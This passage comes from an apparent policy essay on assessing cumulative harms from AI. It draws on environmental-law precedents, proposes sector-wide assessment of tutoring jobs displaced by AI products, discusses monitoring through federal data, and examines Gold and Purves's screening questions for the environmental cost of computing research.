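Environmental law also has an older answer to this problem. For most of the period from 1978 to 2025, federal rules required agencies to consider cumulative effects, meaning a project's impact "when added to other past, present, and reasonably foreseeable actions", whoever carried them out. This definition was dropped in 2020 and restored in 2022, and the Trump administration rescinded all the rules in 2025.

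Paterson uses the Keystone XL oil pipeline to show what reviewers can learn under such a rule. A 2014 federal study considered the pipeline's emissions together with those of another pipeline and estimated that oil from Canada's tar sands produces about 17% more greenhouse gas per barrel over its life than average US crude. After *Seven County*, the government could leave that analysis out.

A cumulative rule for AI would work well for disclosure but badly as a condition of release. For disclosure, Parley's developer would describe the tutoring jobs already lost to similar products and estimate how many more its own release would eliminate. As a condition of release, the rule would protect whichever company released its system early. If the earlier limit of 10,000 jobs applied to the running total, a first system that eliminated 9,000 jobs would pass, while a second that also eliminated 9,000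 would fail because it brought the total to 18,000.

Assessing all the systems together avoids this. In an older NEPA case, *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the Supreme Court held that an agency with several pending proposals that would jointly affect a region must consider their consequences together. A similar assessment for AI might cover every tutoring product on the market, using sales figures from developers and staffing figures from schools. The assessor would compare what happens to tutors with all of the products and with none, so it would not matter that each could be replaced by the others.

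Someone would have to be responsible for assessing the combined harm from many developers' models. The US has no agency that approves AI models. The EU's AI Office is better placed because it supervises many developers and can demand information from them, although each developer's risk assessment still covers only its own models.

A sector-wide assessment can show that a harm exists without showing which product to restrict, so remedies tend to be general. Irwin and Brown describe a proposal from Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three presidents, to spend revenue from AI's productivity gains on creating jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Sperling prefers this to cash payments because workers have more bargaining power when employers compete for them. His proposal fits the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, since people with jobs keep some influence that people living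 on benefits may lose. It also doesn't require showing that any particular model caused the harm.

### Watching for harm after release

Governments could also wait and measure the effects. Monroe (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, maps the federal data on AI's growing use at work. Monitoring has a clear advantage over prediction because it captures what employers, schools and users actually did, including any decisions they based on models that didn't exist when the predictions were made.

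The employment figures are hard to interpret because the number of missing jobs depends on the baseline. A government that chose its baseline after seeing the data could find 1.5 million missing jobs or 3 million, whichever suited its argument. It would do better to set the baseline and the warning signs in advance. For example, it could announce that it would begin a sector-wide assessment if the entry-level share of postings in AI-heavy industries fell 10% below its earlier average while other industries held steady. The present fall of 3% to 8% would not yet trigger one.

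Comparing groups also helps. The Census paper sorted graduates by how exposed their majors were to AI, which gives a better idea of AI's part than a single national trend. A school district could do something similar by introducing AI tutors in half its schools a year before the rest and comparing the tutoring hours it paid for in each half.

Monitoring is a poor defense against harm that nobody can reverse. Retraining can help a tutor who loses work this year. But if Kulveit and colleagues are right about disempowerment, the people monitoring for harm would have steadily less power to respond to it. In the milder version of their scenario, the usual statistics would also show a booming economy. They call for attempts to estimate the degree of disempowerment, which would at least give governments a measure to watch besides growth.

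### Screening questions for small contributions

A third approach keeps the review of individual projects but changes which projects are admitted. Gold and Purves developed it for the environmental impact of computing research. That problem has the same structure as the job example, because each project uses a trivial amount of electricity but their combined use is not trivial.

Gold and Purves (2026) found in *Pushing the Limits* that university ethics policies are vague about the environment. They looked at 24 research-intensive British universities and found research ethics policies for 22. Only 13 of those policies mentioned the environment, most often in general terms such as "impact", and in three universities the only mention was in a policy on misconduct. A couple of universities reserved the right to stop research that did immediate environmental damage. Gold and Purves are more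 worried about what the writer Rob Nixon calls "slow violence", damage so gradual and scattered that people don't usually see it as violence.

They propose four yes-or-no questions:

- Does the research need specialist hardware, such as graphics processors?
- Does it use cloud computing for scale or convenience?
- Do its algorithms need more computing power or storage than typical desktop software?
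- Does it use services that rely on any of these, such as large language models?

A single "yes" answer would send the project to an ethics committee. Reviewers would then check seven things, including whether the team has used as little data and computing as possible, estimated its carbon emissions and shown that a simpler method would not be enough. Researchers would also fill in a chart of likely effects now, in five years and in ten. They would mark each effect as an increase, a decrease or no change, then replace every increase with "no change" and ask whether the project could still go ahead.

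Gold and Purves deliberately avoid numerical thresholds. They cite the EU's figure of 10²⁵ training operations for models with systemic risk, and argue that a model just below it is hardly less systemic than one just above. That is fair, but their own questions also draw sharp lines. A historian who asks a chatbot to tidy some code would answer "yes" to the last question. If 400 of a university's 500 projects used a language model in some way, the committee would have 400 more reviews, most of them trivial. Gold and Purves know that unnecessary bureaucracy could undermine a committee's legitimacy, and they let each university adjust the questions.

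The screen's larger weakness is that it lets small contributions in without adding them up. A committee could find each of the 500 projects justified and still approve an unacceptable total. A budget would fix this. If every project emitted two tonnes of carbon a year and the university allowed 600 tonnes, it could approve only 300 of them unless some were made more efficient. This works for carbon because a tonne counts the same whoever emits it. Lost jobs and lost influence have no such unit, so a budget for them would be much harder to write.

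For other cumulative harms, the most useful item may be whether the harm is necessary, because reviewers can ask this without knowing the total harm. Parley's developer could say whether a version designed to work alongside tutors would teach children as well as one designed to replace them. If it would, the replacement version does avoidable harm, however small its share of the total.

In British universities, even asking whether a simpler method could replace a language model might face legal objections. Guidance under a 2023 law on free speech in higher education suggests that ethics committees should consider only ethical issues and not impose requirements about research quality. A researcher could argue that the choice of method is a matter of quality. Gold and Purves answer that ethics and quality are hard to separate, since poor research wastes resources. They have not yet tested the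 questions with a working committee and hope to find universities willing to run a pilot.
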